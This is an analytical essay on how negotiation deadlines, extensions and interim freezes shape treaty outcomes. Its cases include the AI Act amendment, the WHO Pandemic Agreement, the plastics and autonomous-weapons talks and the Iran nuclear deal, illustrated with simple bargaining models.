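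Haste did more harm to consultation. Civil society groups had too little time to comment properly on drafts, and governments kept them out of the group that wrote the text, partly to move faster. Governments also feared leaks, so they might have excluded these groups even with a later deadline. More time might not have helped the groups much on the biggest questions either. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) shows that they were already asking for a broad scope in January 2023, more than a year before the talks ended, and governments had understood the request.

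Waiting would also have been risky. The United States signed the treaty two months before the election that returned Trump to office, and it would probably not have signed one finished a year later. Hoxtell finds that concern about economic competition and national security has since replaced enthusiasm for binding international rules.

That signature may be worth little, though. The negotiators weakened the rules on companies largely to keep the United States involved, and if it never ratifies, the other countries will be left with the weaker rules anyway. The negotiators could have covered companies by default and accepted that the United States would stay out. Schneider defended the flexible approach, saying countries need room to fit the obligations into their own legal systems, and many European governments thought wide membership mattered more than strict terms. Canada, Japan and Britain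 might also have refused a stricter treaty.

The choice matters less in the EU, where the AI Act already regulates companies, than in countries without such a law. In Switzerland, for example, a government advisory board discussed in February 2026 how to carry out the treaty, and focused on measures such as voluntary industry commitments, codes of ethics and standards, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026).

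## What happens when a deadline is missed

Negotiators often miss deadlines, with very different results. The Council of Europe's committee finished its AI treaty four months after the original date, and the delay did little harm. Governments that were supposed to finish a treaty on plastic pollution in 2024 still disagree about what it should cover. What happens next depends mostly on how much harm the delay does, who bears it, and who can set a new date.

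### What makes a deadline bind

A deadline binds negotiators if missing it would hurt them more than the concessions they would have to make to meet it. The harm has to fall on whoever is holding out. If governments fail to agree on sharing vaccines, patients in the next pandemic will suffer, mostly in countries that make no vaccines of their own. A delegate from a country with a large drug industry can leave a failed conference having lost little.

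A deadline also works better if missing it has automatic consequences. When a labour contract expires, its ban on strikes usually expires too, without anyone having to declare that the talks have failed. A treaty conference that runs out of time has no such automatic consequence, and the governments usually just meet again.

In most treaty talks, the governments that miss a date also set the next one. Giving someone else the power to extend helps only if that party is willing to let the talks fail. Britain needed the consent of the other 27 EU members to delay its exit from the EU. They agreed three times in 2019, moving the date from March of that year to January 2020, partly because an exit without a deal would have hurt them too.

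### Why an expected extension removes the reason to concede

Suppose that on the last night of a conference, a government has one disputed point left. An agreement is worth 10 to it if it wins the point and 6 if it gives in, and an impasse is worth 0. The other side won't concede tonight.

If the deadline is certain to hold, the government gives in, because 6 is better than nothing. Now suppose the chair is certain to allow six more months, and there is an even chance that the other side will give in during that time. If it doesn't, the government can still give in at the end. Waiting therefore leads to 10 or 6 with equal probability, which is 8 on average. Subtracting 1 for the delay leaves 7, which is still more than 6, so the government holds out.

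In practice, the delegates can't be sure of an extension. If its probability is *p* and an impasse is worth *d*, holding out is worth

7*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)

and the government holds out when this is more than 6.

| What an impasse is worth to the government | It holds out if the chance of an extension is above |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 86% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 50% |
| More than 6 | It always holds out |

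In the first row, a government that badly needs an agreement will concede even if it thinks the talks have only a one in five chance of really ending that night. But a government that is comfortable without an agreement will hold out for a much smaller chance of an extension, and no deadline will make a government concede if it prefers an impasse.

The other side can do the same calculation. If both hold out, the chair has to choose between an extension and failure, and will probably choose the extension. The delegates then have less reason to believe in the second deadline than in the first. If they expect a third, neither side gives in during the extra six months, and neither gets the gain it was waiting for.

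A chair who can't credibly refuse an extension may still be able to make it less attractive. In the example, if the extra six months reduced the government's payoff by 2 instead of 1, even a guaranteed extension would be no better than giving in tonight. The chair could ask the governments that want more time to pay for the next conference, or propose that the disputed point go to a vote if the new date passes without agreement.

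### The Pandemic Agreement missed one date and met the next

In December 2021 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate an agreement on preventing and handling pandemics, and to finish it in time for their annual assembly in May 2024. When the negotiators began their extended final meetings, a third of the draft still lacked consensus or had not yet been discussed, according to Think Global Health. They missed the deadline, and the Assembly gave them more time but committed to finishing within a year "at the latest", according to *World Health Assembly agreement reached on wide-ranging, decisive package of amendments* (2024), published by PAHO, WHO's office for the Americas.

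The negotiators met the second deadline. In April 2025 they talked for more than 24 hours without a break, Health Policy Watch reported, and stopped at about nine on a Saturday morning with one dispute left. It was over technology transfer, particularly whether countries could ever compel drug companies to share manufacturing know-how in a pandemic. They settled it the following week, about a month before the Assembly.

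Two things had changed since the first attempt. One negotiator, quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Mistrust, Trump and Multilateralism*, said they had discovered only "right at the end of the two years" that informal meetings were the way to unlock the talks. The United States had also left after President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO and the negotiations in January 2025, although his threat of tariffs on medicines still made governments and manufacturers nervous, according to the NZ Herald.

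The Assembly can adopt an agreement by a two-thirds majority. Under a strict consensus rule, Slovakia might have been able to delay the agreement, because it objected to the text at the last minute and demanded a vote. In committee, 124 countries voted for the agreement, none voted against, and 11 abstained. Third World Network's *WHO* (2025) notes that 83 votes would have been enough. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day, 20 May. However, Poland had abstained because the talks moved too fast for it to complete its domestic review.

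### The annex that negotiators put off

The negotiators met the second deadline by leaving the most contested part for later. Developing countries wanted a guarantee that if they share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, they will receive some of the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. The agreement sets a target that, in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO as they produce it, at least half of that as a donation. But it leaves who must sign what, and when, to an annex. Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025) called this the clearest example of how the text had diluted fairness between rich and poor countries.

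Governments can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, so the agreement still binds nobody a year and a half after its adoption. Making signature wait for the annex was a sensible precaution for developing countries, because countries with large drug industries would have had less reason to finish the annex if the main text had taken effect alone.

The annex was due in May 2026, and the negotiators missed that deadline too. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79* that a main reason was developed countries' reluctance to make companies and laboratories sign a binding contract when they receive a sample. The Assembly allowed another year, with the option of a special session in 2026 if the negotiators finished early. Brazil and Botswana wanted to finish in 2026, while many others warned against rushing.

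The extra time went roughly as the worked example would suggest. Talks in July ended without a breakthrough. In September some delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that in November the Brazilian ambassador who helps lead the talks described considerable progress after two weeks of meetings. But the member states chose the later of two available dates and are now aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

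Extending the deadline may still be the better choice. Buder (2026) argues in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that the extension spared a complicated legal system from a "premature compromise". The contracts are what would make the vaccine guarantee enforceable, so a vague annex finished on time could leave poorer countries with little more than they had during COVID-19. But the delay also gave governments a chance to reopen what they had already settled. In May, Pakistan complained of a sustained effort to "hollow out" the article that the annex is supposed to implement.

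### The plastics treaty missed its date twice

The UN Environment Assembly decided in March 2022 that governments should negotiate a treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. The talks were to end in Busan, South Korea, that December, but they adjourned without agreement. A second attempt in Geneva in August 2025 collapsed. The chair had proposed a compromise without limits on plastic production, and governments for and against such limits rejected it.

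The dispute hasn't changed much since. About 100 countries want the treaty to deal with the growth in plastic production, and the EU has said it can't accept a treaty that covers only waste. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production, because oil and gas are the main raw materials for plastic.

Governments elected a new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, in February 2026. He has spent the year in informal meetings with the heads of delegations, and some campaigners complain that these meetings shut them out, according to Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*. He has also written a guide to the possible treaty articles. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reported in December 2026 that the latest version contains optional wording that would exclude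 plastic production from the treaty. Juan Carlos Monterrey, a former negotiator for Panama, said it "takes us further from a treaty".

The next round is in Nairobi in March 2027, more than two years after the original deadline. Cordano thinks a deal is possible there, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026).

### Why only one of them recovered

The voting rules are an obvious difference. WHO's members can outvote a government that objects. The plastics negotiators have never settled whether they may vote on the treaty when consensus fails, so in practice a few oil producers can block any text they dislike. But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because the pandemic negotiators reached consensus on their text a month before anyone voted, though the possibility of a vote probably made reluctant governments more flexible.

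The departure of the United States also made the pandemic talks easier in one respect, because the remaining governments no longer had to satisfy it. But their agreement won't cover the country with the world's largest drug industry. The United States is still taking part in the plastics talks, where it opposes limits on production.

What each side would lose without a treaty was probably more important. Drug companies and rich countries want quick access to samples of new viruses, which often appear first in poorer countries, and poorer countries want vaccines, so each side has something the other needs. An oil producer that expects to sell more plastic gets little from a treaty limiting production, so for that producer an impasse is close to the case in the last row of the table.

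The pandemic negotiators could also postpone their hardest dispute and still have a treaty about pandemics. The plastics negotiators could likewise agree on waste now and leave production to an annex. But governments that want limits on production have good reason to refuse, because oil producers would have no need to agree to the annex once they had the waste treaty they prefer. The WHO agreement avoids this problem by not opening for signature until the annex is agreed, but a plastics treaty with the same condition might never open for signature.

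"Recovered" therefore overstates the Pandemic Agreement's progress. It has an adopted text and its negotiators have narrowed their differences, which puts it well ahead of the plastics talks. But by December 2026, neither process had produced a treaty that countries could sign.

### The EU's late code and later standards

The EU missed some of its own deadlines after adopting the AI Act. The Act required the code of practice for general-purpose models to be ready by 2 May 2025. Independent experts wrote the code, with comments from about a thousand companies, campaigners and researchers. The Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late and only three weeks before the duties it explains were to apply.

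The Commission kept the application date of 2 August 2025 anyway. The short notice did less harm than it might have, because the Commission couldn't fine developers of these models until August 2026. Most of the leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

The technical standards for high-risk systems took much longer. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. After that date passed, it extended the deadline by four months, to August 2025, but the bodies missed that too, according to the European Parliament. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

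Many governments were also slow to set up the national authorities that would check companies' compliance. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. On 19 November the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems.

### How August forced the amendment through

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, which gave lawmakers a deadline for changing the law. If they had missed it, the duties would have applied automatically, with hardly any of the standards or authorities in place. The Commission couldn't grant an extension by itself, since only the Parliament and the governments together could amend the Act.

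On 7 May, negotiators reached a political agreement to amend the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament approved the amendment in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the governments gave their final approval on 29 June. The amendment appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

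An EU regulation takes effect on the twentieth day after publication unless it sets another date. For the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would have been 13 August, eleven days after the 2 August deadline. Lawmakers made it take effect on the third day instead, "as a matter of urgency", because the deadline was imminent, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the law's official explanations.

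The process took just over eight months, while the original Act took more than three years. The deadline doesn't explain all of that difference, since an amendment is much easier to write than a new law, but what happened in the final weeks is hard to explain without the deadline.

For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or policing, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally scheduled. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than scheduled.

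The Commission had proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than these two dates. Lawmakers instead made the two dates the fixed start. Companies now know when to be ready, and the duties will begin on those dates whether the standards are finished early or late, unless lawmakers amend the law again.

The August deadline put less pressure on lawmakers who liked the strict rules. Without an amendment, those rules would have applied on time, so these lawmakers could ask for something in return for a delay. The amendment also bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. Bargaining power was probably only part of the reason for the ban, because public anger about such images in early 2026 had made it popular anyway.

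Much of the Act stayed on schedule. According to Reed Smith (2026), enforcement of the existing bans, the duties on general-purpose models and most of the transparency rules began on 2 August 2026.

### Sensible repair or a reward for delay

The lawmakers' explanation is that companies faced duties without the standards that would show them how to comply, and that some countries had no authority for them to deal with. Keeping the date would have raised costs without a matching gain in safety. Small companies would probably have suffered most, because large companies can hire lawyers to interpret a vague duty, while small ones may withdraw their products. If regulators had chosen not to enforce the rules until the standards arrived, companies would have learned that they could ignore an application date even if lawmakers hadn't changed it.

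This argument is strong given the situation in the summer of 2026, but weaker as an account of how that situation arose. The Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies fail to deliver in time. The Commission could have started on these when the standards bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025, and governments could have set up their authorities.

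Neither the standards bodies nor the late governments faced consequences for the delay. Companies that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained no advantage over competitors that had waited. Many of the experts who write the standards also work for companies that will have to follow them. There is no evidence that they slowed the work on purpose, but they have little reason to hurry when late standards postpone those companies' duties.

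The people most harmed by missed deadlines had no part in missing them. A job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring system in 2027 will lack protections that were due in 2026 under the original Act. Some effects will also last beyond the new dates, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Delaying the duties by 16 months gives companies 16 more months to launch exempt systems. The effect of this exemption may be modest, since companies that sell AI tend to redesign their products often.

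Critics who think the Act is too strict are also unhappy. Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that high-risk systems still face excessive demands and that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time" (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). On this view, the rules themselves are the problem, so companies will need another delay in 2027.

Lawmakers were probably right to postpone the deadline by the time they voted, but they did little to prevent another postponement. In the amendment's explanations, they tell the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready "in due time", with no consequence if it doesn't. A company deciding in 2027 whether to prepare for December is in much the same position as the government in the worked example. If it thinks a second postponement is likely, it may wait, and if enough companies wait, lawmakers will hear again that industry isn't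 ready. Finishing most of the standards by early 2027 would do more to make the new date believable than any promise not to move it.

### A date that bound nobody

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a petition for a short list of AI bans by the end of 2026. It launched in September 2025, during the yearly gathering of world leaders at the UN, with the support of more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

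By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any such list. Within days of the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

American opposition would have made an agreement difficult under any timetable, but the date also put no pressure on the other governments, whose position would not change if they ignored it. It came from a petition, which can't give anyone a mandate to negotiate. No conference had the job of producing the list, so no chair had a draft to finish, and no government had to ask for more time or explain why.

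The date may have been useful for campaigning. "By the end of 2026" is easier to repeat in a speech than "soon", and journalists can ask ministers in January what they did about it. But the organisers allowed about 15 months for something that usually takes governments years even after they agree to negotiate. The pandemic talks took more than three years, even though millions of recent deaths gave governments a reason to hurry.

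The EU added to its list of banned AI uses in 2026, as part of the amendment that lawmakers had to finish before August. The new bans began to apply on 2 December.

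## Who gains while the talks go on

A deadline puts no pressure on a government that prefers no agreement, and delay can make a willing government prefer that too. While diplomats discuss limits on AI weapons, the countries developing them get better weapons. Their position without an agreement improves every year, so they have less and less reason to accept limits.

### How waiting changes the terms

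In 1950, the mathematician John Nash published a way to predict the terms of a deal. In the simplest case, each side gets what it would have without a deal, plus half of what the two jointly gain by agreeing.

Suppose two governments, A and B, have 100 units to divide, and each would have 20 without a deal. A deal creates a surplus of 60, and if they split it equally, each ends up with 50. Now suppose A is developing a weapon that the agreement would restrict, and this raises what A would have without a deal by 10 a year.

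| Years of delay | A without a deal | B without a deal | Surplus | A's share | B's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| 6 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 7 | 90 | 20 | None | No deal | No deal |

If *a* and *b* are the two disagreement outcomes, A's share is

*a* + (100 − *a* − *b*)/2 = 50 + (*a* − *b*)/2

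Nash's rule picks the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The gains always add up to the surplus, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal.

Each year of delay moves 5 units from B to A. If A loses less than 5 units by talking for another year, A does better by letting the talks continue, and a chair who extends the deadline helps A. By the seventh year, A prefers no deal to any deal B could accept.

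B could try to prevent this by offering A 60 at the start. A would then get the terms it could expect in two years without waiting. But B may not believe that A's weapon will work as well as A says, and B's voters may reject worse terms today if the only reason for them is a weapon A hasn't built yet.

An early deal may not last either. If A signs for 50 but goes on developing the weapon, after four years it will be able to get 60 outside the agreement and will want to leave or renegotiate. The agreement therefore has to both divide the gains and stop A's outside position from improving.

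The terms shift in A's favor faster if A's weapon also makes B less safe. If A would get 40 without a deal and B would get 0, A can expect 70 from an agreement. If an arms race instead harms both sides, so that each would get 10 without a deal, the split stays equal and each government gains 40 from agreeing instead of 30.

Real treaties don't divide a fixed sum, and nobody can measure a government's disagreement outcome this exactly. In later bargaining models, what a party has while the talks continue affects the terms throughout, but what it could get only by walking out doesn't matter unless it beats the current offer. This distinction makes little difference for weapons, because a government can usually build them during the talks as well as after a collapse.

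### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They met informally in each of the next three years and then set up a formal group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts couldn't agree on a report for the convention's review conference in December 2021. That conference ended without progress, and The Japan Times (2021) listed Japan and the United States among the countries that had blocked moves towards binding rules.

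In July 2023, Guterres set 2026 as his target for a treaty. In November 2023, the convention's members also set a 2026 deadline for the experts, but for a much smaller task. Their mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, whose ambassador chaired the group, noted that members wanted the work finished before the end of 2025 if possible.

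Negotiations could not begin, although 42 countries declared in September 2025 that the draft was good enough to start from. A year later, more than 70 countries held that view. The chair opened the experts' last session by telling delegates that their time had "effectively run its course", according to a UN (2026) transcript. They adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, the final day.

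So the experts produced a text under the real deadline, but not under the optional one a year earlier. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the documents, outlines what they agreed. Armies should use autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, with limits on targets, area and duration, and should be able to switch them off where feasible. Responsibility for using a weapon can't pass to a machine.

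The text contains no agreed bans. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, pointed out that a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but was dropped from the final version. American and Russian delegates had deleted or weakened many popular passages, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

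Russia had also slowed the talks by disputing procedure. In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules for the convention's annual meeting unless the other states restricted observers, such as campaign groups. The meeting had to take place informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

Armies kept developing autonomous weapons while the talks went on. Many drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link to a pilot, which the enemy can jam, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is much more useful. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes an arms race that is speeding up the development and use of autonomous weapons. An army that relies on such drones would have given up much more under a ban in 2026 than under one in 2014.

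The delay also helped supporters of a treaty, because their numbers grew. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly to ask the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained. The vote overstates support for a treaty, since the resolution didn't say that the instrument had to be binding. About 100 countries did back binding rules at the conference itself, but their numbers gave them very little influence because decisions there required consensus.

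### Rival timetables in Geneva

The review conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November 2026. Governments arrived with very different ideas of how long the next stage should last.

| Proposal | What the experts would produce | When | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico | A draft protocol, which would bind the states that join it | 2027 | 25 in one year |
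| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| What the conference adopted | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | 2028 | 10 a year |

Schialer's plan gave negotiators a year longer than the seven countries wanted, and campaigners had asked for a strict one-year deadline (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

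The United States argued that governments can update a non-binding document as technology and military practice change, and can start following it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. The point about ratification is good, given how long the nuclear test ban and the first AI treaty have been waiting for theirs. But a document that binds nobody should also be quicker to write, so it's hard to see why it would need more time than a treaty. One delegate told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the Americans were "just kicking the can down the road".

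Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The official final document records that the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but it does not name who objected. The conference's president said afterwards that some countries had also objected to the word "negotiate" in the new mandate. Delegates kept talking through Friday night and announced a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

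That final document gives the experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. It postpones the decision on whether the rules will be binding: the experts' report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether governments should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts will meet for two weeks in 2027, in March and from the end of August, and for ten more days in 2028. The compromise took its end date from Schialer and its number of meeting days from the United States.

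### Whether the outcome was progress

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, calling the mandate "a significant step forward". That description has some merit, since the experts had spent three years on the elements of a possible text and now have two years to write the text itself. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said that military powers had put up many obstacles, but that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

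The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026), and another campaigner told NPR it was a "nothing burger".

Guterres's deadline failed, since governments had not begun to negotiate a treaty by the date he set for finishing it. It may still have done some good, because campaigners and the ICRC organised around 2026. Without that pressure, the American timetable, with its report in 2031, might have been the middle position.

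The treaty's supporters gave up the promise of a binding text to get an earlier date than the Americans wanted. This looks like a bad trade, because the experts will need consensus again in 2028 and any member can still block a recommendation for a protocol. A government that benefits from delay loses little by accepting the date, since it will still have its veto and will probably have better weapons by then.

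The calculation could change if the weapons spread widely. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. If such groups start using them against the countries that developed them, the lack of rules will hurt those countries more than it does now. They might then want a treaty, but controlling who has the weapons would be much harder by then.

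### Leaving the consensus rule behind

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate somewhere else. When the 2021 conference failed, UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations, pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions as examples. In 1996 many governments thought the convention's new rules on landmines were too weak. That October, Canada invited them to return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban, and 122 countries did. The deadline was artificial, but the countries taking part wanted a treaty, and those that didn't could no longer block it.

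The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave many of the most advanced systems unregulated, and countries threatened by a non-member might leave. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the landmine ban since Russia invaded Ukraine.

However, a protocol to the existing convention would have a similar gap, because it too would bind only the countries that joined it. Accepting a weaker text to keep the reluctant powers in the talks is worthwhile only if they are likely to sign in the end, and after thirteen years Russia and the United States have shown little sign that they will. Supporters would probably do better to set a date now for starting separate talks if the 2028 report doesn't recommend a protocol. Opponents who blocked the report would then lose their influence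 over the treaty.

### How an interim deal froze the Iran talks

Iran's nuclear talks with six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) also ran past their deadlines, but what each side could do without a deal changed much less.

Before 2013, both sides had been strengthening their positions. Iran had increased its number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a couple of hundred in 2003 to about 19,000. It was also enriching some uranium to nearly 20%, which takes most of the work needed to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons. The United States and the EU had responded with sanctions that more than halved Iran's oil exports. Each side feared that the other would use long talks to strengthen its position further.

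The interim deal of November 2013, called the Joint Plan of Action, stopped much of this while the negotiators worked on a permanent agreement. Iran agreed to:

- stop enriching uranium above 5%, and dilute or convert its stock of nearly 20% material;
- install no more centrifuges;
- halt the main work on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium;
- give inspectors daily access to its two enrichment plants.

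In return, the United States and the EU imposed no new nuclear-related sanctions and gave Iran relief that American officials valued at about $7 billion over six months. This included $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil money, paid in instalments. The main sanctions on oil and banking stayed in place.

The negotiators missed their first deadline in July 2014 and another that November. They then missed the 30 June 2015 deadline and finished on 14 July, after three more short extensions. Because they went past 9 July, Congress had 60 days to review the agreement instead of 30.

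In the Nash example, the interim deal fixes the disagreement outcomes at 40 and 20. A can then expect 60 whether it settles this year or next, so it gains nothing by waiting and still loses something from the delay. Iran couldn't use an extension to install another thousand centrifuges, and it was still losing far more oil income than it got back. The six powers could extend without worrying that they would face a much larger programme in six months. An extension therefore rewarded holding out less than it usually does.

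Critics thought the relief would make Iran comfortable enough to stall. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, called the interim deal a "historic mistake". Some American senators proposed a bill to impose harsher sanctions automatically if Iran broke the deal or the talks failed. President Obama threatened to veto it because he thought it would wreck the negotiations, and it never became law. The critics had a point, since Iran kept receiving about $700 million a month during the extensions. But it also kept negotiating and eventually accepted much tighter limits, probably because the payments made up for only a small part of the damage from the remaining sanctions.

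The freeze allowed research on better centrifuges to continue. The price of oil also roughly halved in late 2014, which weakened Iran without either side breaking a promise.

An earlier freeze had worked less well. During talks with Britain, France and Germany from 2003, Iran suspended enrichment but kept building a plant at Isfahan to convert uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Its chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, later told an Iranian audience that the calm created by the talks had helped Iran finish the plant. The talks failed in 2005 and Iran restarted the plant.

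### What became of the Iran agreement

Under the final agreement, Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the agreement's limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from it in May 2018 and restored the sanctions within six months. A year after the withdrawal, Iran began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the UN's sanctions came back into force that September.

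The agreement fully held for less than three years after it took effect in January 2016. It's hard to blame the freeze or the slipping deadlines for this, because Trump had campaigned against the agreement's terms. But the freeze fixed the two sides' positions only while they negotiated. Carrying out the agreement then made it easier for the United States to leave, because Iran needed years to rebuild its programme once it had shipped its uranium away, while the United States had only suspended its sanctions and could quickly restore them.

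### Whether AI talks could have a freeze

The Geneva mandate contains no freeze, so governments can develop and use autonomous weapons while the experts are writing. A narrow freeze might cover the weapons the ICRC most wants to ban, those that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict. Countries could promise not to use them until the 2028 report.

Checking such a promise would be difficult. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but a software update could let a drone that used to wait for a human decision attack without one. Armies would have to share mission records or let outsiders examine their software, which they would rarely do in wartime. Investigators might learn something from wreckage and particular attacks, but probably too late and too seldom to reassure an enemy. Russia and Ukraine are therefore unlikely to agree to a freeze while they are at war.

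A freeze on training more powerful general AI models looks somewhat easier to check, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors would still need answers to several questions:

- Where are the advanced chips? A few companies make most of them, so governments could track sales, though many chips are already in use or have been smuggled.
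- What are the declared data centres doing? The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and inspectors would have to tell these apart without copying trade secrets.
- Are there secret sites? Intelligence agencies could look for unusual power use and construction, but developers could also split a training run between smaller sites.
- Are developers getting more from the same chips? Better methods would go on improving models even if nobody bought another chip.

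The last item could undo a freeze the way Isfahan undermined the one in 2003. Governments could also limit some kinds of research, but new methods are ideas and code, which are much harder to inspect than a building. A limit on computing power would therefore slow the change in each side's position but not stop it.

Governments would also have to agree on when to freeze. In the Nash example, stopping after two years fixes A's share at 60, when it could have expected 70 two years later, so A would want compensation. If the United States were ahead of China in AI, China could complain that a freeze locked in the American lead, much as India complained about the test ban. American companies would object to leaving expensive data centres idle.

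The six powers could ease sanctions in return for Iran's freeze. Most governments that want limits on AI have nothing comparable to offer the United States or China. Those two could each stop in return for the other stopping, provided that each could check the other. Some nuclear powers did roughly this when they suspended their tests during the test ban talks, and they could use seismometers to detect a large explosion in another country. For AI, the United States and China would need to develop and test equivalent inspections before the freeze began, perhaps by opening a few data centres to each other's experts early in the talks.

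## How expiry and review clauses work in treaties

Governments that can't halt a technology's development can still limit how long rules about it bind them, or agree to review the rules on a set date.

### Why a treaty that ends can be easier to sign

A government may turn down a treaty that would probably benefit it because it fears being on the losing side for decades. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, argues that a fixed term can remove this obstacle. In her model, from *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), governments can learn how a treaty will divide its gains only by living under it. They can sign one long treaty, or a short one that they renegotiate once they know more.

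Suppose governments A and B each expect a treaty to be worth 10 units per decade. An unforeseen development will shift 6 units per decade from one to the other, and each is equally likely to be the loser. Under a twenty-year treaty, the winner ends up with 32 and the loser with 8. If the treaty instead expires after ten years, they can return to an equal split for the second decade. After subtracting 1 from each for the extra negotiations, the winner gets 25 and the loser 13.

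Renegotiating lowers the average payoff from 20 to 19, so governments that cared only about the average would sign for twenty years. But a government that could get 10 by staying out would end up with less than that under the long treaty if things went badly. With the short treaty, it would get more than 10 whether or not they did.

One common way to include dislike of risk is to subtract *r* times the variance from the average, where the variance is the average squared distance from the average and *r* measures how much the government dislikes risk. If the shift is *s* per decade and renegotiating costs *c*, the long treaty is worth 20 − 4*rs*² and the two short ones are worth 20 − *c* − *rs*². Governments therefore prefer to renegotiate when

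3*rs*² > *c*

The left side is the harm from being stuck with the original terms, and the right side is the burden of changing them. Doubling the uncertainty quadruples the harm from being stuck.

Koremenos's model also includes noise, meaning changes in the parties' fortunes that the treaty didn't cause, which makes it harder to learn how the treaty is working. If *r* is 0.02 in the example, the long treaty is worth 17.1 to each government and the short ones are worth 18.3. But if a recession hides so much that the governments can correct only a quarter of the shift, the short treaties are worth 16.8, and the twenty-year treaty is again the better choice.

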